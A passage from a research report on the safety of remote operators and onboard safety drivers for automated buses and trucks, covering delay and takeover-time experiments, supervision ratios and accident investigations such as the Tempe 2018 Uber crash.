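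| Delay added to video (one way) | Measured video delay (one way) | Delay added to commands (one way) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 62 ms | 0 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 136 ms | 0 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | 211 ms | 0 ms | 50% |
| 225 ms | 287 ms | 0 ms | 37% |
| 150 ms | 211 ms | 75 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 287 ms | 100 ms | 10% |

Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 ms of added one-way video delay, but the program had already failed half its runs at 150 ms. Going by the measured delays, most of the collapse came between 136 and 211 ms.

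The direction of the delay seems to matter little. The program completed 11 of 30 runs with 225 ms added to the video alone, and 9 with the same total split between video and commands. This is a good reason to compare experiments by their round-trip delay.

The program failed half its runs at a round-trip delay of roughly 220 ms, but this limit does not apply to people. The volunteers in Ingolstadt drove a winding road slightly faster than the program did, with a delay of about 366 ms, and stayed in their lane nearly as well as without added delay. The comparison is rough because the roads were different, but people can slow down and learn to steer early, whereas this program had no means of allowing for the delay. The result is a warning mainly for companies that want a distant computer to do the steering. It also suggests that a small increase in delay can have a large effect when steering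 is already close to unstable.

### Delay and sudden hazards

Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, included the hazards that the Ingolstadt experiment lacked. They analysed how 25 people, mostly from a university and 27.5 years old on average, remotely drove a simulated car. Pedestrians got off a bus and crossed the road, a box rolled into the car's path, and other vehicles swerved. The routes also included roadworks, a broken traffic light and a faulty level crossing.

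After the operator moved the wheel, the equipment took at least 413 ms to show the result on the screen. The researchers added 100 or 300 ms, for totals of roughly 500 to 700 ms, and sent the video at either 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second. Each person also drove once with no added delay and much sharper video.

Adding 300 ms of delay rather than 100 ms produced more small steering corrections but hardly changed the average speed, which was around 23 km/h. The crash rate was 2.29 times as high with the longer delay, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 7.55, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of almost a third to a rise to more than seven times the rate. There were too few crashes to tell whether delay causes them.

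With 100 ms added and the poorer video, the participants crashed about once in every three or four drives, at speeds that would be slow for a city bus. They were untrained and the researchers had put many hazards on the route, so working operators would presumably do better. Every drive had a delay of at least 413 ms, so there is no way to tell how many of the crashes the delay caused. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also did not report how long each driver took to brake for each hazard, which is needed for the stopping-distance calculation.

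### What a remote operator cannot see or feel

Situation awareness is knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is about to happen. Drivers build it as they drive, partly from things they barely notice, such as a slight slide of the rear wheels, a shout from the pavement or a cyclist at the edge of their vision. A remote operator receives much of this in a weaker form or not at all. An operator who has just answered a call also did not see the previous minute, and may not know that a child ran behind the parked van ten seconds ago.

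The German Aerospace Center, DLR (2025), and Delft University of Technology compared low-speed driving from inside the vehicle with remote driving. Remote driving was significantly worse in both driving quality and driver experience. In one remote condition, the operator's station reproduced the vehicle's movements, but this brought no noticeable improvement. Slow driving produces only weak forces, so motion feedback might still help at highway speed, where a truck driver can feel a trailer beginning to push.

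Picture quality also limits what an operator can understand. Neumeier asked people to rate compressed video clips of ten real driving scenes and say whether they could drive using them. The analysis covered 70 respondents. In eight of the scenes, at least one level of quality was good enough, but for a rainy night in the suburbs and a rainy highway at dawn or dusk, the respondents rejected even the best picture they were shown. These are opinions about short clips, not measurements of driving. They still suggest that an operator may see worst in the same weather that triggers a request for help from the ADS.

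Poor picture quality may also slow people's reactions. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, Hoffmann and others found significantly longer reaction times at the two heaviest compression levels in an earlier experiment.

### Five seconds lost to reading

The experiment closest to a working freight operation took place in North East England and used a 40-tonne truck, built on an electric Terberg tractor unit and linked by 5G to a remote driving station. *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (Li, Zhang and Edwards) compared remote drivers who were monitoring the truck with remote drivers who were reading when they were needed.

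*Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (Newcastle University, 2024) reports that reading delayed remote drivers' reactions by 5.3 seconds on average and their decisions about what to do by 4.2 seconds. Lead author Shuo Li describes the first delay as the time a driver needs to get physically ready to take control, and the decision as "GO" or "NO GO". The two delays may overlap, so they should not be added together.

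The worked example assumed five extra seconds for an operator who must first be called. Reading delayed the Newcastle drivers by 5.3 seconds compared with monitoring, even though they were already on duty. In that time, a truck at 65 mph travels 154 metres and a bus at 50 km/h travels 74 metres, in addition to the distance covered during the ordinary reaction time.

The 5.3-second delay comes from distraction, though, not from distance. A safety driver who was reading in the cab would lose time too. The experiment does rule out a plan in which remote staff do other work between calls and are still expected to prevent a collision. Such a plan is tempting for an operating company because staff who only watch a truck drive itself cost as much as drivers.

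Direct comparisons of remote and onboard drivers facing the same sudden hazard are hard to find, especially for loaded buses or articulated trucks. The onboard driver's half-second advantage in the worked example therefore accounts only for equipment delay, not for any time a remote operator loses because the scene is harder to read on a screen.

### How many vehicles one person can watch

Most of the hoped-for savings from remote staff depend on how many vehicles one person can cover. Over two decades, researchers' answers have ranged from two to twelve.

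*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), from Coventry University, attributes much of this disagreement to experiments that mixed two tasks, watching vehicles and dealing with their problems. The Coventry team therefore tested watching alone. In the experiment, 24 participants watched between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles in a suburb modelled on Coventry. They had to notice which vehicles might need help and pass them to a separate remote operator to deal with. The team measured the participants' decisions, workload and situation awareness.

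Situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and monitoring worked best with five to seven. With only three, despite the lighter workload, participants tended to micromanage and often handed over vehicles unnecessarily.

The paper's abstract reports that supervisors could handle temporary surges of up to nine vehicles without a significant loss of performance, but Moran (2025), in *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?*, reports that performance dropped considerably at nine. A visible drop among 24 people can fall short of statistical significance, which may explain the difference. Under either account, nine vehicles is a poor basis for planning a normal shift.

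Moran also reports that participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, which is close to the time a person needs to evaluate a situation fully before acting. A bus at 50 km/h travels 181 metres in that time, and the standby operator would still have to take over afterwards. The finding of five vehicles per person is therefore sensible for spotting a bus stuck behind a delivery van, but it does not support the idea that one person can prevent collisions for five buses.

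The Coventry figure of five is also not comparable with Waymo's ratio of some 43 cars per assistant, because Waymo's assistants wait for requests, while the Coventry participants had to find the problems themselves. In a service based on requests, the number of vehicles each assistant can handle depends mainly on how often vehicles call and how long each call takes.

Suppose one operator looks after five buses, and each bus needs help once an hour at random. If each call takes one minute, the other four buses occupy the operator for about four minutes an hour, so roughly 7% of calls arrive while the operator is busy. If each call takes five minutes, the share is about a third. Many more passengers then have to wait, even though the ratio of staff to vehicles is the same. A storm or network fault that stopped all five buses at once would be worse still, and the average ratio doesn't reflect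 that risk.

### Remedies and their blind spots

Researchers have tried to reduce the effects of delay, poor image quality and overload. Most of their evidence comes from slow driving, stationary vehicles and recorded scenes, and none of it shows an operator preventing a crash with only seconds to act.

The simplest remedy for delay is to drive more slowly. Neumeier calculated that, with a total delay of 200 ms, a vehicle on a route through Ingolstadt would have to slow to about 42 km/h to be safe, only 3 km/h less than usual. The calculation was for a car in ideal conditions and involved no test drives.

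A predictive display shows the operator where the vehicle probably is now, instead of where it was when the camera took the picture. The Ingolstadt team cites work by Frederic Chucholowski showing that such displays can help with delay. They suit steering well, because a computer can predict a vehicle's movement over half a second quite accurately. However, they cannot show a pedestrian who steps off the kerb during that half second, because the camera images of that moment have not yet reached the operator.

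Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found that better video partly made up for delay. With 300 ms of added delay and video at 2,000 kilobits per second, participants drove within 2 km/h of their speed under the best conditions, but the researchers could not show this with poorer video. They also propose monitoring an operator's heart rate for early signs of overload. The evidence for this is questionable because, in their table, heart rate and the interval between heartbeats both rise with delay, when a faster heart rate should mean shorter intervals.

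A better alert may be the most practical remedy for supervisors. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) extended the Coventry work with a display that shows how likely each vehicle is to need help. The visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions, which had been the main weakness of people with too few vehicles to watch. The tests used vehicles that had stopped or become stuck. Fewer unnecessary interventions would save time and reduce annoyance in those cases, but the result does not show that supervisors would react faster to danger.

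*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rank vehicles by urgency. Each vehicle sends a short message listing the road layout, the objects it has detected and its planned path. The model produces a written explanation of the situation and an urgency score from 0 to 10, so that the operator can deal with the most urgent case first. On recorded driving scenes, the system made 19.9% fewer errors in judging whether a vehicle needed intervention than a standard model given the same kind of information as text.

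The messages are about 40 kilobytes each, compared with 25 megabytes for raw images, and crossed a public 5G network in 80 to 200 ms instead of 800 to 1,000 ms. But the model took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, and a truck at 65 mph would travel 128 metres in that time, before the operator had an alert to read. The researchers created the bad driving plans by replacing a human driver's path with a different kind of manoeuvre, so the scenes may not resemble the mistakes that a real ADS makes.

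A more basic weakness is that the model receives only what the vehicle has detected. If the ADS has missed a pedestrian, the message will not include one, and a plan to drive straight through that spot will look safe. Neumeier's method for saving bandwidth has a similar flaw. It keeps the lane ahead and recognised objects sharp and blurs the rest of the picture. People who viewed the result judged it good enough for remote driving, but an object that the software fails to recognise is blurred for the operator too. Both remedies work best when the automation has interpreted the scene correctly, which is when an operator is less useful.

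## Experiments on drivers who supervise automation, and on human-machine teams

A safety driver has a direct view of the road, brakes within reach and no radio link that can fail. These advantages prevent a crash only if the safety driver notices that the ADS is making a mistake and corrects it in time. Psychologists have doubted for more than 40 years that people can do this reliably. Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants, made the argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The better the machine works, the less practice that person gets, and they are left with the tasks the engineers could not automate.

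### Why watching is harder than driving

Attention fades quickly when nothing happens. Calvert, Parkin and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research before a British minibus trial in *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses*. In work such as air traffic control, military surveillance and long-distance driving, vigilance drops within the first 15 minutes and sometimes within five. A review they cite concludes that constant watching is hard mental work and wears people out, though some researchers blame boredom. If that review is right, telling a safety driver to concentrate harder may only tire them sooner.

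Ordinary driving is also tiring, but less dangerously so. Calvert and colleagues describe an experiment by Saxby and others that compared active fatigue, which comes from constant steering and correcting, with passive fatigue, which comes from watching a system that rarely needs help. Only passive fatigue made people worse at braking or steering in an emergency.

Trust grows over a longer period. A safety driver who has watched the ADS handle the same junction 500 times has good reason to expect it to do so again. Researchers call it complacency when people rely on automation more than its performance justifies, but drivers can believe that their experience justifies this reliance. In the fatal Tempe crash of 2018, the safety driver of a test car was looking at a phone. People also learn to ignore a warning system that raises too many false alarms, and are encouraged to assume that all is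 well when a system hardly ever raises an alarm.

Manual skill probably fades over months or years. Airline pilots who use automation extensively have raised this concern, and Calvert and colleagues expect a similar risk for bus staff. Short trials cannot measure this loss because their participants were driving ordinary buses a week earlier.

When something goes wrong, the safety driver has to rebuild situation awareness before doing anything useful. Drivers can look up and grab the wheel quickly, but they may not yet know which way to turn it, because it takes longer to work out, for example, that the bus is drifting because the ADS has misread a lane marking and that a cyclist is alongside.

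### How long drivers take to respond

The largest collection of measurements is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but individual conditions averaged anywhere from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

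Much of that range reflects how much time drivers had. Takeovers took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little or no danger. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, so a long takeover time does not necessarily mean a slow driver. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative because the researchers changed one thing at a time.

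| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert | 1.19 s longer |
| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 s longer |
| A warning, instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |

The stopping-distance example assumed that a safety driver who has been passively watching needs 3 seconds before the air brakes begin to respond. The measured averages suggest this is about right, or slightly too long. With the urgent average of 2.25 seconds, the truck at 65 mph would stop in about 161 metres instead of 183.

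But safety drivers often face a harder task than the people in these experiments. Of the 520 averages, 486 came from conditions in which the vehicle prompted the driver to take over. An ADS can issue a prompt only if it has detected a problem, and the most dangerous mistakes are those it has not detected. Zhang and colleagues also note that the published averages omit participants who never reacted. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that almost all of them involved cars.

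Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment it lists, young drivers in dense traffic took 3.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 seconds. If those times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, about one driver in 20 would need more than 5.7 seconds, during which a truck at 65 mph travels 165 metres.

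Takeover times have been much shorter in real vehicles than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four car manufacturers had reported, less than half the average from the experiments. They therefore warn against applying simulator results directly to the road. However, the drivers, situations and timing methods also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a simulator.

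### First input and good control

Researchers do not agree on when a takeover is complete. Some measure takeover time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer to measure until the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. They chose this measure because the time to act deliberately varies a lot between situations, while the time to get hands and feet into position hardly varies.

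A driver's deliberate input can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A driver may keep control of a car through a violent swerve that would make an articulated truck jackknife or throw a bus's standing passengers to the floor.

Calvert and colleagues describe British experiments, some with a real automated vehicle, in which people drove more cautiously for up to 55 seconds after taking over than they had before the automated stretch, mainly by going slower. Caution is not a fault, but it suggests that those drivers were still readjusting long after a takeover-time study would have stopped measuring.

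According to a review by Liang and colleagues, outcomes improve when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but get worse if the warning comes far too early. A driver who sees no danger may mistake an early request for a false alarm. They propose that the vehicle predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. This might suit a planned handover at the end of a highway, but it would not help when the ADS has failed to detect an obstacle.

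### Professional drivers in a real truck

Professional drivers react very quickly under good conditions. *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving* (Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth, 2020) analysed data from 20 truck drivers from ordinary haulage firms, whose average age was 47. They rode in an automated Mercedes-Benz truck at about 90 km/h on a German test track, and could play a geography quiz on a tablet while the truck drove itself.

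The drivers faced three kinds of takeover. A yellow signal gave them at least 10 seconds' notice before a bend, and a red signal required them to take control at once, although nothing looked wrong. In the most critical version, the red signal came as the truck suddenly twitched to the right. Drivers with their hands off the wheel took an average of 1.22 seconds to start steering or use a pedal after the yellow signal, 1.11 seconds after the red signal alone and 0.84 seconds when the truck twitched. Nobody took longer than 2.31 seconds.

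These times are close to the average from the car manufacturers' reports, and they are the best evidence that someone in the cab can act within about a second. Lotz and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have responded to the twitch instinctively because they felt the truck move. A remote operator at an ordinary desk would not feel that movement.

But the experiment was far easier than a working day. The drivers had practised seven takeovers beforehand, every takeover came with a signal, and the whole session lasted about 45 minutes. The truck drove itself only on straights four kilometres long, which take less than three minutes at that speed, so nobody watched long enough for attention to fade. The drivers had no obstacle to avoid, and the researchers did not measure how well they steered afterwards. Lotz and colleagues describe the times as probably the fastest anyone could expect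 in those situations.

### Where shuttle operators look

In *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, the Swedish team of Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025) studied the eight operators of small automated shuttles in service on a 3.7-kilometre route through Linköping. The operators were experienced bus drivers. In one part of the study, they wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of a shift so that the team could measure what they watched while supervising. The team classified every glance by its direction and by whether the traffic situation called for it.

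Operators failed to look left in 21% of the cases where they should have. The figure was 38% for looks to the right and 58% for looks to the rear.

Sleepiness does not seem to explain why operators missed much of what was happening around the vehicle. In a separate two-month study at the same site, operators rated themselves sleepy on only 1% of shifts, although 27% of shifts followed less than six hours' sleep.

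The shuttles moved at about 13 km/h and braked for almost anything near them, so the operators may have judged it unnecessary to check every side street. The study also compared them with a theoretical standard of attention, not with the same people driving an ordinary bus on that route. Bus drivers presumably skip some of those looks too. Even so, a safety driver who has not looked to the right cannot correct an ADS that has missed a cyclist there.

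### Six bus drivers on an automated minibus

*Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024), from the University of the West of England, is the most detailed account of the job. It is based on interviews with all six safety drivers of an electric minibus that carried passengers in Oxfordshire in 2023. The bus first ran for five weeks on a 12-minute loop around a business park, at up to 20 mph. It then ran for seven weeks between the park and Didcot Parkway station, a 10-kilometre round trip with a 40 mph section.

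The operating company, First Bus, advertised the job on a depot noticeboard and chose from its own drivers. It considered their experience, collisions over the previous five years, passenger complaints and attitude to the trial. The six drivers had 4 to 16 years' experience of driving buses.

Training took less than two days. The drivers first tried the bus on a disused airfield, then spent a morning in a classroom, then practised on the route, where each had to complete at least two laps. They took no formal test. The trainer told them to take control whenever they were in doubt. The drivers said afterwards that they would change nothing about the course.

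On a normal day, two safety drivers shared the bus and swapped every two hours. They tried one-hour turns at first because the work felt intense, but went back to two hours within four days. All six drivers said the job was not boring, and they reported being less tired than after an ordinary shift. Several of their reasons were unrelated to automation, such as having fewer passengers and no cash to handle.

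The interviews show that the drivers trusted the bus more each week. At first, some were frightened and took control at every junction. By the second service, they let the bus drive almost the whole route when it was empty or traffic was light. One driver said the bus had mounted a kerb at a roundabout that same day. The driver had not intervened at once because the bus often went close to the kerb but "usually corrects itself".

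That driver may have been right about the bus, and neither service had a safety incident or near miss. But a driver who waits to see whether the automation will correct itself has less time to act, and at 40 mph a bus travels 18 metres every second.

By then, the drivers mostly took over for comfort rather than safety. They knew where the bus tended to brake harshly and took control beforehand so that passengers would not be thrown about. They also took over in heavy traffic to avoid holding up the cars behind. Predicting what the automation will do on a familiar route is a skill, but it offers little protection against a mistake the bus has never made before.

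The six disagreed about who was responsible while the bus drove itself. Some said the human was entirely responsible, while another thought the system was partly responsible because it was doing the driving. Flower and colleagues recommend that future training settle this question.

The study relied on interviews and did not measure takeover times or eye movements. The drivers were also proud of the project and keen to stay on it, which probably made their accounts more favourable. The study's most useful finding may be that the automation's shortcomings may have kept the drivers alert, which Flower and colleagues call ironic. Three of the drivers took control two to four times on each 12-minute loop, and all of them had to press override buttons at crossings. A better ADS would have given them much less to do, as Bainbridge warned.

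### Human alone, machine alone, or both

Experiments outside driving suggest that a human and a machine together are not necessarily safer than either alone, even though each can catch the other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had each tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

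On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended most on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI achieved alone.

Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate the pattern.

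| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

These tasks differ greatly from supervising a bus. Most asked people to choose among a few options with the AI's suggestion in front of them, and in more than 95% of the combined systems the human made the final decision. On a bus, the ADS acts without waiting for the safety driver's approval, and the driver has a second or two to intervene. Success in driving is also measured differently, because missing one pedestrian matters more than thousands of slightly awkward lane changes. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that including a human may be worthwhile if it prevents rare but very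 serious errors, even when average accuracy falls. Their results also varied enormously between experiments.

The underlying logic does carry over, and a simple formula makes it clearer:

R = m(1 − c) + u

Here R is the number of dangerous events per million miles with a safety driver aboard. The ADS makes m dangerous mistakes per million miles, the safety driver corrects a share c of them, and u is the number of new dangerous events that the safety driver causes by intervening wrongly. Without a safety driver, the number is m, so the safety driver helps only if mc is greater than u.

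If an early ADS makes 10 dangerous mistakes per million miles, and a safety driver corrects 60% of them but causes 0.5 new ones, the total falls from 10 to 4.5, so the safety driver is clearly worthwhile. If a later ADS makes only 0.5 mistakes, and a less attentive safety driver corrects 40% of them while still causing 0.5, the total rises from 0.5 to 0.8. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good measurements of c or u for heavy vehicles. The minibus drivers took over many times without any reported harm, which suggests that u can be small on a slow and familiar route. Under this formula, a safety driver can be essential in a trial and of doubtful value later, even if neither the person nor the training has changed much.

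### When the machine backs up the human

Automatic emergency braking reverses these roles. The human drives, and a radar or camera system monitors the road ahead, warns of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. This keeps the driver busy, and the system can monitor the road for ten hours without the lapses in attention that affect people.

Crash records support this arrangement. In 2020, Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared crash rates for heavy trucks at 62 haulage companies. Trucks with automatic emergency braking had 41% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead, and 12% fewer crashes overall, than trucks without such aids. Trucks with only a collision warning had 44% fewer of these crashes and 22% fewer overall.

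The warning did at least as well as the braking, but the companies, trucks and routes may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the braking is useless. It suggests that much of the benefit comes from alerting a person who is already driving, with hands on the wheel and a fair idea of what is in the next lane. Somebody who has only been watching is less ready to respond to the same alarm.

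The two arrangements also differ in how the backup fails. A truck driver's lapse of attention does not make the radar less likely to detect a queue of cars, so the backup usually still works. But when a human backs up an ADS, the ADS's good performance causes the human's attention to lapse. Drivers can come to rely on emergency braking too, but it intervenes so rarely and unpleasantly that it gives them little reason to stop doing the driving themselves.

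Teoh compared human-driven trucks that had these aids with human-driven trucks that lacked them, so the results do not show whether a human-driven truck with the aids is safer than a driverless truck, which also brakes by itself. The results raise the standard that a driverless truck should have to meet, because the fair comparison is with a good driver in a modern truck. They cannot be assumed to apply to city buses, where false alarms endanger standing passengers.

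### Shorter shifts, cameras, manual driving and practice

The easiest way for companies to keep safety drivers effective is to shorten their turns at the controls. The minibus drivers managed two-hour turns without reporting any trouble, and the shuttle operators in Linköping could take short breaks when they needed them. Both arrangements seem to have prevented serious fatigue. They seem less effective against wandering attention, which can set in within 15 minutes. The shuttle operators were rarely sleepy but still missed many of the looks they should have made. Swapping drivers every 15 minutes might work better, but it would require two people on every vehicle.

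Cameras can detect some of the lapses that rest does not prevent. British Safety Council's *TfL to roll out anti-fatigue eye-tracking tech on London Buses* describes a safety standard that Transport for London published after trials on about 400 buses. Sensors follow the driver's eye movements, blinking and head position. If they detect signs of fatigue, the system warns the driver with a sound and a vibration, and alerts the control team almost immediately.

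This equipment is for people who are driving. A trial on 400 buses shows that it is practical, but does not show that it prevents collisions. It would probably have caught a safety driver looking at a phone, but is much less likely to catch one who is facing the road and thinking about something else. Ahlström and colleagues warn that there is no quick technical fix for vigilance. They favour combining education, flexible scheduling, monitoring and honest reporting of fatigue, which depends on trust between staff and employers.

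Giving the safety driver something to do has better support, as long as the task is part of driving. Calvert and colleagues cite earlier research in favour of regular periods of manual control, which should also slow the loss of skill. The frequent takeovers on the minibus also support this approach. A game or a phone call is no substitute, because a handheld device adds more than a second to the average takeover time. The drawback is that the operating company pays for automation it doesn't use during manual driving. Under the European rule on dual mode vehicles, any period of manual control would also have to begin and end at a standstill.

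Practice has the clearest measured effect. In the experiments collected by Zhang and colleagues, people responded one second faster the second time they had to take over, and the truck drivers in Germany also became faster after their practice laps. But participants usually repeated the takeover within the same session, often with the same hazard, so part of the gain may come from knowing what to expect. It is uncertain how much of the gain would last through six months of uneventful service.

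Simulators may be the best way to keep up that practice, because they can present failures that would be too dangerous to stage on a road. Calvert and colleagues describe a simulator study of 25 professional bus drivers, from which Brookhuis and de Waard concluded that an ordinary licence should not entitle someone to drive a partly automated vehicle without thorough preparation. The safety drivers in Oxfordshire had less than two days of training, and those in Linköping had four. That was enough to teach experienced bus drivers to operate the vehicle, but the missed looks in Linköping suggest that supervising it well is a different skill.

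## What accident investigations found

In most experiments on safety drivers, a signal told the drivers when to take over and nobody could get hurt. Accident investigators study events with no such signal and a real risk of injury. Vehicle data sometimes lets them establish to a tenth of a second what the software detected and where the human was looking. But the evidence is uneven. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, has completed investigations of two crashes involving automated driving systems. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two more as open in April 2026, and none of the four concerns a full-size driverless bus or truck. Accounts of the other accidents below come from police, a city programme or the company that built the vehicle.

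### Tempe, 2018: a safety driver with time to act

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

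| Time before impact | What the ADS did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drove normally | Looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 s | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
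| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Had not yet reacted |
| 0.02 s | Gave up control | Began to steer |
| 0.7 s after impact | Was no longer driving | Braked |

Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the ADS would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely, not just to reduce the speed of impact. Uber relied on the safety driver to handle such emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the pause began.

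The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond. It counted the lower figure from when the car came out of a bend 74 metres from her. That figure is slightly too low because the NTSB subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, although a braking car covers less ground each second. The stopping formula gives the driver about 2.7 seconds to notice and respond.

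The driver of an air-braked bus would have had less time to react, about 1.2 seconds after the bend, assuming a deceleration of 4.5 m/s² and a 0.4-second brake lag. An alert driver who took 2 seconds to react would have hit the woman at about 27 mph, compared with the car's 39 mph.

The investigation also produced rare evidence of what a remote operator might have seen. On the car's forward video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. When police recreated the scene under the same lighting, an officer in the driver's seat could see a stand-in pedestrian from 194 metres. With two seconds' warning and half a second of equipment delay, a remote driver would have had to react within about 0.4 seconds to stop in time. The view through the windscreen was far better than the video, though newer cameras may do better at night.

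The safety driver did not use that view. The phone was streaming a television show, and the driver looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The driver had completed three weeks of training and 73 automated laps of the route, and had earned a reward for good performance a few months earlier.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from the driver-facing camera. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second crew member from its cars, partly to run more of them.

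Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's system on, put two people in each car and monitored their attention in real time.

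### Las Vegas, 2017: eleven seconds without a horn

The attendant on the Las Vegas shuttle was paying attention. According to NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), the shuttle detected the reversing truck 45 metres away, began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres short of it, as programmed. The attendant pressed the emergency stop just before the shuttle came to rest, and then the attendant and passengers waved at the truck driver. The shuttle had been stopped for 11 seconds when the truck hit it, and nobody was hurt.

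The truck driver had seen the shuttle coming and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. The driver then looked in the other direction to let a pedestrian clear the alley. A bus driver in the shuttle's position would probably have sounded the horn or backed up. The shuttle's horn button was on the hand-held controller, which lay in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's reversing and mistaken expectation. It added that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. The operating company, Keolis, then told attendants to take out the controller at the start of every trip and keep it available.

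The shuttle's French manufacturer, Navya, could watch live video from its control centre in Lyon. It could also have driven the shuttle from there, but never did because the network delay would have made this unsafe. Delay matters much less for sounding a horn. A remote supervisor who was already watching and had a horn button could have used it several times in 11 seconds. But participants in the Coventry monitoring experiment took 13 seconds on average to respond, so a supervisor watching several shuttles might still have been too late.

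### Columbus, 2020: an accident caused by braking

On 20 February 2020, a shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped abruptly from 7.1 mph, and a passenger fell from her seat to the floor. The shuttle had not hit anything, and nothing was in its way. *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles* (2024), by Smart Columbus, the city programme that ran the service, reports that the manufacturer, EasyMile, traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. The software was programmed to stop the shuttle whenever it broke any of a set of safety rules, as this deviation did.

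Nobody aboard had time to act when the shuttle stopped suddenly. *EasyMile autonomous shuttles barred from carrying passengers* (Duncan, 2020) describes video from inside the shuttle in which the safety operator is chatting with the passengers when the stop throws him off his feet. A safety driver can override an ADS that fails to brake, but can do little about one that brakes suddenly for no visible reason. The operator was standing, which put him at greater risk than the seated passengers.

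The operator then chose to restart the shuttle to get it out of the road while a passenger shouted at him not to move it. The passenger who had fallen went to hospital with minor injuries. The city programme later told operators to avoid moving a vehicle after an incident unless a supervisor or the police instructed them to, and then to use only manual mode.

NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, halted passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states (Insurance Journal, 2020). The plan for their return included seat belts, warning messages and more training. EasyMile also adjusted its safety rules, but Smart Columbus (2020) acknowledged that this would reduce sudden stops, not eliminate them. Seat belts can work on a small shuttle where everyone sits, but they would not help standing passengers on a city bus.

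### Tokyo, 2021: an operator restarted the shuttle

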